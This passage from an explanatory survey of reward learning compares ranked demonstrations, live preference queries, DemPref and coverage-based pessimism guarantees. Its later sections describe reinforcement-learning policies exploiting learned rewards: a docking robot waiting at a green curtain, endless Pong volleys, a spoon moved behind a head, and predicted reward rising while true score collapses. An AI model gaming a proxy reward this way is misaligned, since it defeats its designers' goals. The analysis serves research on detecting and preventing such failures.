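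The robot can still narrow down which features the teacher may have neglected. If people attend to a feature, its value usually varies little between demonstrations. The method compares the observed variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator either attends to the feature or ignores it. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The method may miss a neglected feature if it could not vary in the demonstrations.

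Ranking can sometimes correct this kind of neglect. A teacher who couldn't control the distance to the laptop while steering may still notice it when watching the recordings, and differences in that distance then provide useful comparisons. This fails if the distance is the same in every recording, or if the teacher overlooks it again while ranking.

In their earlier study, Merker and colleagues instead asked twelve people to give more demonstrations by guiding a real robot arm by hand. When the robot gave no guidance, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on average. When the robot named the neglected feature, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly better, but only if the learner also gave that feature more weight when interpreting them.

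Their October 2026 paper replaces the extra demonstrations with questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a posterior estimated from the demonstrations and approximate it with a Gaussian. They then change it for each kind of feature:

- For a well-demonstrated feature, the learner keeps its estimate.
- For a neglected feature, it discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally plausible.
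- For an irrelevant feature, it assumes that the weight is close to zero.

The result is called an informed prior. The learner then chooses questions by information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the learner tends to pick trajectories that differ in those features. It can also add an explanation, such as a request to focus on the distance to the laptop, and it then assumes that the answer depends only on the named feature.

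They tested the method on two simulated tasks, carrying a utensil near a stove and coffee near a laptop. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the four relevant features. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, relative to the range of true rewards. Averaged over all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task. Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading estimates. When the method wrongly flagged a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded a good estimate and the learner started at a disadvantage.

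Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but the score later fell. The simulated teacher considered only the named feature, so its answers never showed how to balance distance from the laptop against, say, keeping the cup upright.

Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks under all four conditions. After ten questions, the prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped by a similar amount alone, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier and their purpose clearer, and reduced the workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. However, participants did not significantly prefer the explanations, and some wanted to balance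 the goals themselves.

Adding explanations to the standard method helped these people, but in simulation it eventually made the results worse. The difference may be because real people don't completely ignore the other features, or because they answer more accurately when they have one feature to watch.

This is good evidence that targeted questions and explanations work once the learner knows what the demonstrations missed, but it does not test the whole process with human teachers. A simulated demonstrator, rather than the participants, gave the demonstrations and neglected one feature. The researchers told the learner which feature it was and told the participants what to value.

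Merker and colleagues compared the workload of people who answered questions with that of people who had guided the robot arm by hand in the earlier study. Both groups had received explanations.

| Workload, from 0 to 100 | Answering queries | Guiding the arm by hand | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

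Answering questions was clearly less physically demanding, as expected when people click a button instead of moving a robot arm. Overall workload did not clearly differ, but with only 12 people in each group, the comparison can't rule out a substantial difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points in favour of demonstrations to about 18 in favour of questions. The groups also did different amounts of work, since one gave 20 answers per condition and the other gave six demonstrations. The comparison has little bearing on T-REX when recordings already exist, because the teacher then only has to rank them.

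### Comparing groups of behaviours

Kompatscher and colleagues tried to get more labels from each judgement. Their program arranges up to about 200 behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The teacher selects two groups, removes any behaviours that don't fit, and says which group is better. The program then pairs up members of the two groups. If one group has eight members and the other has six, this creates eight preferences. Using all 48 possible pairs often led to policies that got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

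The ten experts each used both this program and ordinary pairwise comparison, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each. The group method produced 86.7% more preferences on average, and 10.8% of them were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. Its policies earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group method more useful but harder to use, and it took more mental effort.

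The number of preferences grows faster than the information they provide, because one judgement creates several related preferences. A simulation supports this. When every method had the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the learner led to worse policies than pairs did. Groups chosen by a simulated teacher did better than pairs, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078). That teacher used the true returns to choose groups covering the whole range from bad to good, whereas a person would have to judge that range by eye.

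### Letting the teacher choose the pairs

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), the teacher constructs each pair of behaviours and states which is better. This combines the two jobs, because the teacher supplies ranked demonstrations two at a time but remains involved throughout training.

The learner's questions provide at most one bit each on average, but a teacher who knows the right reward can sometimes choose a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which provides two bits. To do this, the teacher has to know which possibilities remain. For example, a lesson about where the mug goes is wasted if someone else has already taught it to the household robot.

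In simulations, the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed accuracy grew in proportion to the number of features. With 20 features, the learner needed about 32 rounds when it chose its own questions, and 16 when teachers always knew what it had learned. It needed about 22 when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons. These teachers could use any conceivable pair, but a real task may not offer pairs that are as informative.

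The proposed remedy is an understanding statement, a pair that the learner shows the teacher before a turn to indicate what it has already learned. The learner tracks what the teacher has taught it and what it has shown the teacher, then picks the pair that best corrects the teacher's outdated beliefs about what it knows. This reduced the number of rounds from about 22 to 19. A simple summary of the learner's current estimate didn't help when there were 20 or more features. Ordinary questions can also inform the teacher. In an online survey in *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), people could infer what a robot was learning from the questions it asked.

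Mirenzi and Admoni also had 101 people teach a simulated robot to arrange a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Participants took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Targeted statements led to a more accurate final reward than no statements or simple summaries, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences). In the participants' own turns, targeted statements led to more progress than no statements, but not significantly more than summaries. The study also included conditions in which the learner chose the questions, but the paper doesn't analyse them, so it doesn't show that real people choose better pairs than the learner would.

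### Requirements, signs of failure and remedies

| Requirement | Approach | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay available and wait for the learner | Interactive queries | Long gaps between questions, complaints or unanswered questions | Prepare questions in batches |
| Keep one standard | Interactive queries | Different answers to repeated pairs | Repeat some pairs, suggest breaks and show very different pairs first |
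| Give answers that fit a single order | Interactive queries | A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A | Show the three behaviours together and agree on a criterion |
| Tell similar behaviours apart | Both | Many ties, or answers close to chance | Allow "About Equal", or give recordings the same rank |
| Notice details that matter | Both | Missed collisions or other small faults | Show measurements and key moments |
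| Supply a wide range of quality | Ranked demonstrations | Recordings fall into a few groups that look alike | Add intermediate and better attempts, or recordings of other people |
| Cover every important feature | Ranked demonstrations | A feature never varies, or varies widely without affecting the ranking | Record new situations, or ask targeted questions with explanations |
| Teach without seeing the results | Ranked demonstrations | Redundant or overly safe recordings | Vary the starting position, or show the teacher an early policy and collect more recordings |
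| Know what the learner has already learned | Teacher-chosen pairs | The teacher repeats old lessons | Show the teacher a pair that corrects the outdated picture |

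## How far do few labels go, and does combining the approaches help?

Twelve demonstrations can be ranked in 12! (about 479 million) ways. If all of these rankings are equally likely beforehand, a complete ranking contains log₂(12!), or about 28.8, bits of information. It also implies an answer for each of the 66 possible pairs, but some of these answers follow from others. Once the teacher has ranked A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information.

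A consistent teacher therefore doesn't have to judge all 66 pairs. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 33 comparisons:

1. Split the recordings into four groups of three and sort each group. This takes at most 3 comparisons per group, or 12 in total.
2. Merge the groups into two sorted sets of six, by repeatedly comparing the best remaining recording from each group. This takes at most 5 comparisons per merge, or 10 in total.
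3. Merge the two sets of six in the same way, which takes at most 11.

Merge sort needs fewer comparisons, but it never checks an answer, so one mistake can put several recordings in the wrong place. Redundant answers make mistakes easier to catch.

T-REX trains on about 6,000 pairs of segments per game, but the label on each pair depends only on which demonstrations the segments came from, so the labels together contain at most 28.8 bits of information from the teacher. The extra pairs help because they expose the network to many more combinations of game screens, but this variety comes from the recordings.

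Pair counts increasingly overstate the information in the labels as the set grows. Twenty-four recordings give 276 pairs, about four times as many as twelve recordings do, but a full ranking of them contains only 79 bits of information. A set of 100 ratings on a five-class scale, the kind of data that Kharyal and colleagues use, can imply 4,000 pairs but contains at most 232 bits.

### Sixty-six labels against thousands

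In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on both expert demonstrations and live comparisons. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with this system in an appendix, and count no more than 66 labels for T-REX and 3,400 for the combined system. The table shows the seven games that both teams tested.

| Game | Best demonstration, combined system | Best demonstration, T-REX | Score, combined system | Score, T-REX |
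|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 1,188 | 4,100 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 79 | 33 | 85 | 221 |
| Enduro | 803 | 84 | 1,200 | 587 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 13,235 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Pong | 0 | −6 | 19 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 99,450 | 800 | 14,000 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 600 | 500 | 747 |

T-REX scored higher in three games: Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest. (The accompanying text names only Q\*bert and Seaquest, and the best demonstrations for Beam Rider and Breakout differ slightly from those in the main T-REX results.)

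The figure of 3,400 labels seems to be a mistake. The scores that Brown and colleagues quote for the combined system match a table of runs that used 6,800 labels, plus 1,000 that a program generated from the demonstrations. The gap in labels is therefore about twice as large as they state. But the combined system doesn't need that many labels to beat pure imitation, which it did in seven of nine games with only about 1,000. Ibarz and colleagues didn't test it with anywhere near as few as 66.

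The combined system also had better demonstrations than T-REX, by a factor of 38 on average according to Brown and colleagues. Most of that average comes from Q\*bert and Seaquest, where its best demonstrations were 124 and 169 times better, respectively. T-REX had 12 demonstrations per game, while the combined system had between three and nine and also needed to know the demonstrator's actions. T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and the combined system beat its own in three of nine. These counts are weak evidence about the methods because the combined system had much higher scores to beat, such as 101,120 points in Seaquest compared with 600 for T-REX.

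The teams also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms, which can matter as much as the labels. Ibarz and colleagues tested their algorithm without demonstrations on 3,400 labels and compared the results with those Christiano and colleagues had obtained with another algorithm on 3,300. The algorithm Ibarz and colleagues used scored 4,000 in Beam Rider and 1,400 in Enduro, while the earlier one scored 10,000 and 0. Training length may also have differed, since the combined system trained for 50 million steps of four frames each and T-REX for 50 million frames.

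Each of T-REX's three wins has a possible explanation other than better use of labels. In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface for air, but the agent never learned to do so because Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from it and substituted a small penalty. In Breakout, the automatic labels favoured mediocre demonstrations and lowered the score. In Q\*bert, the T-REX policy found a repeatable trick even though its learned reward tracked the true score poorly.

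Programs supplied the labels for both sets of scores. When people supplied them, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games instead of seven. The combined system did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, better in Beam Rider and about the same in most other games, although each game had only one run with human labels. The combined system's paid labellers made errors on 5–10% of pairs, while the T-REX workers' majority vote was wrong on 12–41%. The paid labellers had an easier job because they judged clips of 1.7 seconds instead of whole games. Some of their disagreements with the score were also deliberate, because in Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart.

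The comparison shows that a ranking of 12 poor recordings can be enough to learn a useful reward in several games, but not that one ranked pair is worth 50 or 100 live comparisons.

### Counting hours instead of labels

The labels also take longer to provide than the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues assumed that a person labels 750 pairs of short clips per hour and plays at 15 steps per second. At these rates, 6,800 labels take about nine hours, while the demonstrations take from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

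A teacher who ranks demonstrations for T-REX has to compare complete games. The table gives estimates of how long this takes for two Atari games, based on the average length of the expert's games and assuming the teacher watches both videos side by side at normal speed.

| Task | Breakout | Enduro |
|---|---|---|
| Play one game | 1.3 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Play 12 games | 16 minutes | 1 hour 52 minutes |
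| Make 33 comparisons of whole games | 43 minutes | 5 hours 8 minutes |
| Total for ranked demonstrations | 58 minutes | 7 hours |
| For comparison, 3,400 clip labels | 4 hours 32 minutes | 4 hours 32 minutes |

In Breakout, ranked demonstrations take about a fifth as long as 3,400 clip labels, but in Enduro they take longer. These estimates are probably too high for weak players, whose games tend to be shorter. A teacher could also save time by watching each recording once and taking notes. T-REX's main experiments used recordings of a partly trained agent, so no one had to play the games.

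The time per live question also varies. In *LEMUR* (2026), a study of learning from teachers with conflicting goals, each human teacher labelled 200 pairs of clips over eight sessions in less than 30 minutes total. This is over 400 labels per hour, but the teachers were the researchers themselves. People in the *FARPLS* study labelled about 300 pairs per hour. If the learner needs 45 seconds to generate each question, the rate falls to about 60. To avoid tiring volunteers, Tung and colleagues limited their study to three methods, or 36 questions per person.

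### Demonstrations and live comparisons in one training run

The combined system works as follows:

1. It trains a policy to imitate the expert's demonstrations.
2. It runs this policy, and the teacher compares 500 random pairs of clips from the results.
3. Optionally, a program pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labels the demonstration as better.
4. It fits a Bradley–Terry reward to all the labels, then trains the policy on the demonstrations again, this time using the learned rewards as well.
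5. The policy practises for 100,000 steps, the teacher compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set of labels. This step repeats 500 times, with fewer new labels each time.

The system picks clips at random because choosing them by disagreement between reward models was slower and no better. During policy training, it also penalizes the policy unless it assigns the expert's action a higher value than every other action by a fixed margin. This penalty helps the policy retain the expert's behavior, but also makes the expert's mistakes harder to unlearn.

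Demonstrations help most when random exploration rarely reaches anything worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require long exploration, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q\*bert, demonstrations with 1,133 labels beat 6,800 labels without demonstrations, and at the assumed rates they took about three hours of human time instead of nine. Across the nine games, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as the full set.

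Adding comparisons improved on imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, where it made performance much worse unless the system also used automatic labels. In Enduro, the agent could easily outplay the expert, and the demonstrations held it back. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the penalty for departing from the expert's actions, the score rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge.

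The teacher's nine hours of labelling are also spread over about ten days. The human labellers worked about every six hours, after roughly 12 rounds of training. At that pace, 500 rounds take around 40 sessions of 12 minutes each.

### One demonstration, then questions

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, needed far fewer answers. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, of which their tasks had only three or four. The demonstrations provide a prior, which is the learner's estimate of the weights before it asks anything:

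prior(w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ)

Here w is a possible set of weights, Φ is the total amount of each feature in the demonstrations, and β is how much the learner trusts the demonstrations. The formula is a simplification, since an exact version would also account for how well all other trajectories score under the same weights. Suppose the demonstrations' return is 10 points higher under one set of weights than under another. The learner then gives the first set a probability of 55% if β is 0.02 and 88% if β is 0.2. Each answer to a comparison then updates these probabilities through the Bradley–Terry model.

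In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a moon-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task, so a single demonstration replaced 10 to 25 answers. But in the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, learning was slower when it started with three demonstrations instead of one, because the learner became too confident in the wrong weights.

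Palan and colleagues also tested asking the teacher to rank a few trajectories. Picking the best of three has three possible answers and gives at most 1.6 bits of information. Ranking all three has six possible answers and gives up to 2.6 bits. In simulations, ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five, which gives at most 2.3 bits. In one version of DemPref, the demonstration is one of the options, and whichever trajectory the teacher ranks first takes its place in the next question. This version learned faster in three of four tests and helped most when the original demonstration was poor.

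Fifteen people tried to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, and inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. The researchers chose these numbers because they made the two methods about equally accurate with a simulated teacher. More people thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and more said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both), but they did not find it significantly easier to use. The robots trained only on demonstrations often put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that they never reached for the goal.

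This is good evidence that 15 questions can be more useful than four extra demonstrations. But nobody in the study trained the arm with questions alone, so only the simulations show what the demonstration added.

### Why the demonstrations come first

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a longer paper on DemPref, argues that collecting demonstrations before asking questions provides at least as much information as the reverse order. The total information is

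information from demonstrations + information from answers, given the demonstrations

Recording the demonstrations takes the teacher the same effort whenever it is done. Recording them before the learner asks for comparisons can only help, because the learner can then avoid asking about what the demonstrations have already shown.

The argument is sound for one question, but not always for a series, because the learner plans only one question ahead. It also assumes that the teacher would give the same demonstrations in either order, but a teacher who has seen the learner's questions may realise what it hasn't yet learned and demonstrate that.

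In simulations of four tasks, with 100 runs each, starting with the demonstration had a consistent but small advantage. Having a demonstration at all made a much larger difference, especially during the first few questions.

The same paper gives a rule for when to stop asking. The designer sets a threshold in bits for each question, and the learner stops when every question is expected to provide less information than its threshold. Suppose the threshold for each question to the docking robot's teacher is 0.2 bits. The question about the rug initially provides 0.53 bits. If the teacher picks the shortcut over the rug, asking again provides 0.21 bits, just above the threshold. If the teacher picks it again, another repeat would provide only 0.03 bits, so the robot should stop. Setting the threshold is difficult because the designer must decide how many minutes of a person's time one bit is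 worth.

### Old comparisons from an imperfect rater

Sometimes the fixed data consist of comparisons that somebody has already made, perhaps without knowing the task very well. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* introduces an algorithm for this case, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL). It describes the person who made the comparisons, the rater, with two numbers:

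- β is how deliberately the rater answers. At 0 the answers are random, and at very high values the rater always picks the trajectory that they score higher.
- λ is how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater's own weights differ from the true ones by random errors with a standard deviation of 1/λ, so at a λ of 10 each weight is typically off by about 0.1.

This distinction matters because random mistakes average out over many comparisons, while a rater with the wrong weights repeats the same mistake.

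PSPL first uses the old comparisons to form a posterior over the rewards, and the recorded trajectories to form one over the dynamics. It then continues much like dueling posterior sampling (DPS), and at the end returns the best policy for the most probable model. PSPL aims for low simple regret, which is how far this final policy falls short of the optimal one. Poor attempts during learning don't count, so the method suits a robot that practises in a simulator better than a person walking in an exoskeleton.

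The exact posterior is hard to compute, so the practical version approximates each draw from it. It randomly leaves out about a quarter of the new answers and 40% of the old ones, adds noise to the prior, and fits the model to the remaining answers.

In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, PSPL had lower regret than DPS, even though both started from the same 1,000 old comparisons. Regret fell with more old comparisons and with a more deliberate or knowledgeable rater. PSPL still had lower regret than DPS when it assumed the wrong values of β or λ, which is useful because λ cannot be estimated reliably from a single task.

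However, a program gave all the answers in these two tasks, and each setting had only five runs. A thousand comparisons is also a lot for RiverSwim, which has 12 state-action pairs. Answering them would take about two and a half hours at the pace of the teachers in *LEMUR*. In a third experiment, on generating images, PSPL started from 50,000 real human preferences and again beat DPS. But an automatic scoring formula both answered the new questions and measured the final result, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer PSPL's images.

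The paper's theoretical guarantee is harder to accept than these results. Its bound on simple regret shrinks exponentially with the number of old comparisons and has no term for which states the recordings cover. With 1,000 comparisons and an error probability of 10%, the bound is practically zero after a single new question. But a learner whose recordings never reached the large reward in RiverSwim could not be that close to the best policy.

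### Dividing three hours of a teacher's time

*Balancing the Budget* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed annotation budget for language models between writing example responses and comparing responses. It assumes all other costs are equal. For a robot they usually aren't, because the teacher has to come back between rounds of training to answer live questions.

Suppose the owner of the docking robot has three hours. The reward is a neural network that takes camera images of the room as input, and the robot practises in a simulator between sessions. A run lasts 30 seconds, and comparing two whole runs takes 40 seconds. Comparing two short clips takes 12 seconds, the pace in the *FARPLS* study.

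| Activity | Amount | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Record runs of varied quality, including practice and resetting the robot | 12 runs | 24 |
| Rank the runs | Up to 33 comparisons | 22 |
| Answer questions about the robot's own attempts, in eight sessions | 400 pairs of clips | 80 |
| Test the learned reward on pairs left out of training | 100 pairs of clips | 20 |
| Compare the final policy with the best recording, without knowing which is which | 20 pairs of runs | 13 |
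| Keep in reserve for new recordings | As needed | 21 |

The exact amounts are a matter of judgement because none of the experiments identifies a best ratio. Recording demonstrations comes first because even one can save many questions and show the robot places it would not find by itself. Ranking them takes only 22 more minutes and identifies which ones the learner should not imitate. The learner can then fit one reward to the ranking and the answers together, because the Bradley–Terry loss applies to both.

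Live questions get the most time because they cover behaviour that the recordings don't contain. If 40 of the 400 live questions are repeats to check consistency, and the owner answers 12% of questions wrongly, the other 360 provide at most 170 bits of information. The 100 test pairs are worth the time because they are needed to tell whether the reward is any good. If the reward predicts 80 of them correctly, its true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%.

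The form of the reward could change this plan most. If three or four known features describe what the owner wants, one demonstration and about 15 questions may be enough. People in the DemPref study needed about 30 minutes for this, and the owner could spend part of the remaining time on testing. If good recordings already exist, the owner can skip making new ones and rank more of them. Ranking 24 recordings takes at most 89 comparisons, or about an hour.

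If the robot has to find its way through several rooms to reach the dock, more of the time should go to demonstrations, as the results for Montezuma's Revenge suggest. If the owner can barely steer, one careful demonstration and more questions would be better than a dozen similar recordings. Questions about clips are also better when runs are long, because ranking whole runs would use up the three hours.

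If the learner takes 45 seconds to choose each question, the owner can answer only 84 in the 80 minutes instead of 400, so the learner should prepare questions in batches between sessions or pick them at random. If the owner can't return after the first day, the 80 minutes for live questions should go to more varied recordings and a longer ranking, but nobody could then correct the reward if the robot found a way to exploit it.

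## What happens when the learner behaves in ways nobody compared?

A learned reward is only a guess about behaviour that no comparison included. Reinforcement learning tends to find behaviour for which that guess is too high, because such behaviour earns the most predicted reward. As training continues, the policy can move away from the compared behaviour, so that its predicted return rises while its true return falls. Coverage is how well the compared behaviours represent those the trained policy will produce. A learner can extend its coverage during training by asking the teacher to compare examples of its current behaviour, but not if it learns only from a ranking finished in advance.

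### Two features that rise together

Suppose a green lamp hangs beside the docking robot's dock. The learner describes each step by two features: whether the robot is on the dock, and how much green its camera sees. The camera sees one unit of green from the dock and none elsewhere on the demonstrated routes. The three demonstrations spent 4, 3 and 1 steps on the dock, so they also collected 4, 3 and 1 units of green. The learned reward for a step is

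a × (1 if on the dock, otherwise 0) + b × (units of green)

The teacher cares only about docking, so the true weights are a = 1 and b = 0. But the ranking depends only on a + b. Weights of ½ and ½ therefore give the demonstrations the same returns as the true weights, and the same loss, 0.49. If training starts with both weights at zero, they stay equal, because every comparison changes them by the same amount. More recordings of this kind wouldn't help, and a test on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem.

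Now suppose a green curtain hangs two steps from the start, well away from the dock, and no demonstration went near it. At the curtain, the camera records three units of green per step.

| Run | Steps on the dock | Units of green | True return | Return with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best demonstration | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct route to the dock | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Drive to the curtain and wait | 0 | 24 | 0 | 12 |

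A policy trained on the equal weights drives to the curtain and stays there. One query, asking whether the direct route to the dock is better than waiting at the curtain, can distinguish the equal weights from the true ones. Under the true weights, the teacher chooses the dock with probability 99.8%, compared with 0.2% under the equal weights. If the two rewards are equally likely beforehand, the answer gives 0.98 bits of information, while comparing any two of the demonstrations gives none. With a + b fixed at 1, any reward consistent with the teacher's answer has b below ¼, which makes docking the best policy.

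A live learner can reach this query without planning it. It trains on the equal weights and drives to the curtain, and the teacher sees the result. With T-REX, someone would have to think of recording a run to the curtain and ranking it last. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar confusion in CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

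### When the questions stop

Christiano and colleagues tested asking all the questions at the beginning of training. They used 700 simulated labels on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game, and the resulting policies performed poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later reached states that the early clips didn't show. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same long volley endlessly. T-REX produced similarly long games in Pong.

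The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during policy training. Their experiment supports this when the labels cover early behaviour, from a policy that is still close to random. It is weaker evidence against ranked demonstrations, which can include fairly skilled play.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a test that avoids this weakness. They took the reward model from the best run of their full training procedure, which had learned from thousands of labels on increasingly skilled play, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed.

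The original agents could have found the same loopholes, but a loophole that appeared often in their behaviour also appeared in the clips sent for labelling, so the next update could lower the reward for it. During live training, the score still dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. This is good evidence that continued labelling matters even after one policy has trained successfully on a reward.

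### Accurate on test pairs, wrong for the policy

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied fixed comparisons in more detail. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the cause, like the green in the docking example. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does, and a program labelled pairs of the resulting trajectories using the true reward. The largest datasets had 52,326 pairs from 324 trajectories. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with those trained on the true reward.

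| Simulated task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards also gave the poor policies higher returns than the good ones. In the reaching task, the poor policy had a predicted return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The failures therefore came from the rewards, not from a weak training algorithm.

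In the feeding task, almost every recorded spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward reducing the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the policy folded the arm and spun it.

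More comparisons helped the feeding task much more than the reaching task. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons, the feeding policy succeeded 6%, 44% and 60% of the time, while the reaching policy succeeded 4%, 5% and 10% of the time. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. When the reward model's inputs left out the food, the feeding policy succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when they included it. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

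Reward models with higher test accuracy did not reliably produce better behaviour. Some with 99.5% accuracy on validation pairs led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the training data (a distance of 0.21 instead of 0.23), but less closely on the states that the trained policy visited (0.71 instead of 0.60). Testing on held-out comparisons from the same recordings is therefore necessary, but it can't show whether a reward is safe to optimise.

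### Coverage and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, explain why this can happen even when the reward model has the right form. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let xᵢ be the difference in features between the two behaviours in comparison i, and let

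V = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ

This matrix records how strongly the n comparisons tested each direction in feature space. With probability 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where θ is the true set of weights and C does not depend on n. The error shrinks as labels accumulate, but only as measured by V. In the docking example, every comparison changed both features equally, so V is zero in the direction that trades docking for green. The inequality then allows any error in that direction.

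Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by a cautious estimate of its return:

cautious value = (Φ − v)·θ̂ − f √((Φ − v)ᵀ(V + λI)⁻¹(Φ − v))

Here Φ is the policy's expected feature total, v is a reference such as a typical behaviour in the data, f sets the width of the confidence region, and λ is a small constant. The subtracted term is large when the policy differs from the reference in ways the comparisons barely tested.

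In the docking example, with the best demonstration as the reference, λ = 0.1 and f = 1, the direct route has an estimated advantage of 2 over the demonstration and a penalty of 0.9, for a cautious value of 1.1. The curtain has an estimated advantage of 8 but a penalty of 53.8, for a value of −45.8. The pessimistic learner chooses the direct route, so a pessimistic learner can beat the demonstrator. The direct route offers more docking and more green together, a combination the ranking tested. If f were above about 2.2, however, the direct route would also have a negative value, and the learner would do no better than repeat the demonstration.

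The guarantee for the pessimistic policy is

shortfall from the best policy ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²) × √((Φ\* − v)ᵀ(V + λI)⁻¹(Φ\* − v))

where Φ\* is the best policy's feature total, B limits the size of the weights, and γ is smaller when reward differences can be larger. The last factor measures coverage. It involves only the best policy, so the data need not cover every bad policy. Plain maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with just four actions in which its expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more however many comparisons it receives. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

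Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to general reward models, including neural networks. Their algorithm keeps every reward that explains the labels almost as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the highest return, relative to a reference, under the least favourable of these rewards. For a candidate reward r, define its error on a pair of trajectories as the true difference in return minus the difference that r predicts. The coverage coefficient is

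C = largest value over r of (mean error between target and reference) / √(mean squared error on pairs like those in the data)

or zero if that value is negative. The target is the policy that the learner hopes to match. The coefficient is infinite if some reward is right about all the compared pairs but overrates the reference relative to the target. When it is finite, the learned policy falls short of the target by at most an amount proportional to C/√N, where N is the number of labels. Doubling C therefore quadruples the number of labels needed for the same accuracy.

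Zhan and colleagues also prove that when the data cover good behaviour only step by step, some tasks leave a shortfall that no number of trajectory comparisons removes. The data can contain every good action without ever showing those actions together in one trajectory. Even if the target policy is at most twice as likely as the data to take any given action at any given step, a whole ten-step trajectory can be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times rarer in the data than under the target policy.

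These guarantees require the true reward to be among the candidates and the labels to follow the assumed choice model. Finding the worst reward is also generally computationally hard, so Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation for practical use.

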